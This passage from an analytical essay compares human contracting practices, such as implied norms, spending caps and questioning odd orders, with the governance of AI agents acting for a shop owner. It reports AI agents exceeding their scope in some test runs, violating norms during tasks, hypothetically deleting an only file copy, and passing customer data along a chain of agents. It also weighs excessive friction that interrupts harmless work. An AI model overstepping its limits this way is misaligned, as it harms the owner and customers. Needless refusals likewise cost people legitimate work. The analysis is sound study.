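People may also resent limits, as many of the human agents did in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment. Some of the businessmen in Macaulay's study thought that a detailed contract showed distrust and led the other side to do only what it literally required. If AI agents don't react this way, their owner can impose tight limits without losing goodwill, and can change his mind about a task halfway through without causing resentment.

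The evidence for this is indirect. Narrow tools reduced failures in the tests by Do and colleagues, and the product that asked before continuing didn't complete fewer tasks, but neither study measured whether limits made an AI agent work less carefully. The idea needs a direct test, because a model that learned from human writing could reproduce the human habit of doing less for someone who seems distrustful. Even if it doesn't, tight limits would block some spending that the shop needs.

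### Norms that nobody writes into the contract

Even tight limits leave gaps, and people fill many of them with what they know from outside the agreement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it, that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and that she would feel ashamed.

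Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a contract includes more than its written terms. Courts and customs supply implied terms, which is why people can risk making incomplete agreements. They think designers can't avoid leaving gaps in an AI system's goals either, so the system must be able to predict what a community would consider wrong and count that disapproval against an action. They doubt that fines or exclusion from business would carry over to AI, but they think designers could create a natural counterpart to guilt by penalising the system for actions it predicts people would condemn.

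A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients need urgently, nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, breaking it may be the worst thing the worker could do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot had to get its values from a reward that somebody specified, but today's AI agents are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including text about vases, apologies and builders who exceeded their instructions. People then rate the models' answers. One can reply that this training already teaches models much of the custom that human contracts rely on. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, which Hadfield co-wrote, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) accept that models absorb many signals about norms and values from their training data.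 But they consider rules that depend on context underexplored, and give the example of a model that recommends a bar to someone where alcohol is prohibited.

The test results support both sides to some extent. Without any statement of scope, the models in the paired test stayed within the limits in most runs, which a robot given only a reward for carrying boxes would have had no reason to do. But they went too far in some runs, and Long and colleagues cite research in which AI agents did much worse than people on social common sense and often violated norms while working on a task.

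The reply therefore seems more convincing about a model's ability to explain norms than about its ability to follow them. A model may be able to explain why nobody should delete the only copy of a file, and then delete it while tidying a folder. General training also can't teach an agent customs that exist only in one shop. If the owner always keeps old product pages for his accountant, the agent will have to learn this from him.

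### Questionable orders in a chain of AI agents

An employee's judgement is also a check on the orders she receives. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero from February 2026, applies Barnard's zone of indifference to AI agents that delegate to one another. According to the paper, today's models carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a rule from the system's operator. When agents pass a task down a chain, a small misunderstanding can reach the end without any of them questioning it.

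Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to tell customers about Saturday's sale. The agent asks a second agent for the customer list, and the second tells a third to upload the list to an outside mailing service. Each instruction looks routine. The third agent doesn't know that the customers never agreed to share their addresses, and the first may not know that the addresses have left the shop.

A rough calculation shows why the width of the zone matters. If three people each have a 30% chance of noticing a problem, it gets past all of them about 34% of the time (0.7³). If three AI agents each have a 5% chance, it gets past all of them about 86% of the time. Both figures assume that each person or agent notices problems independently. Copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same things, in which case a longer chain adds even less protection.

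Tomašev and colleagues recommend "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an AI agent stops to question a request that passes the safety rules but is ambiguous in context. They also want stricter controls on irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or sending an email. Similarly, the developer should stop before she exports the customer list. Too much friction, however, interrupts harmless work. If each job passes through three AI agents, and each agent independently questions 10% of harmless requests, about 27% of harmless jobs stop at least once.

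Agency law offers a simpler safeguard. Kolt explains that a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes the principal consents, or if she can't reach him and an unforeseen situation requires action to protect him. The shop owner could similarly forbid an AI agent from passing on work or access without his permission. This would keep delegation chains short but lose some of the time savings.

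The warning about chains comes from an argument about organisations, and Tomašev and colleagues support it mainly with analogies. Jiang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it, because their AI agents kept obeying requests that had become pointless. Park's results complicate it, since some models resisted pressure when a choice plainly involved safety or honesty. But those choices made the moral issue obvious to the model. In a chain, the AI agent that uploads the list may never see the fact that makes the upload wrong, so a firm refusal to do obvious harm won't be enough.

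The table sets out how far each practice can work for the shop's AI agent.

| Practice | What sustains it among people | Verdict for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Written exclusions | The agent reads them and wants to keep the work | Transfer well, especially with access limits |
| Change requests | The supplier doesn't want to work unpaid | Transfer if software forces a pause and requests are few |
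| Spending caps | Anyone can check a single number | Transfer well if they limit the total |
| Reporting without fixing | False reports cost the agent trust | Transfers, but needs an automatic record |
| Stating the purpose | Shared background and training | Promising but little tested; needs stated limits |
| Learning from past dealings | Memory of the principal's reactions | Transfers as saved rules the owner can edit |
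| Restraint about extras | Extra effort costs the agent time | Needs an explicit rule and a separate copy for trials |
| Extra effort as goodwill | The agent gives up something she values | Doesn't transfer |
| Liability and withheld pay | The agent has money to lose | Deter the owner and the maker, not the AI agent |
| Reputation | The agent wants future work | Informs buyers but gives the AI agent no motive |
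| Wages that widen the zone of acceptance | The job is worth keeping | Don't transfer; training sets the zone |
| Restraint in imposing limits | People resent distrust | Probably matters less; needs a direct test |
| Professional custom | Upbringing, shame and the disapproval of others | Transfers partly; models know more custom than they reliably follow |
| Questioning odd orders | Conscience and having to answer for the result | Designers must build it in, especially for chains |
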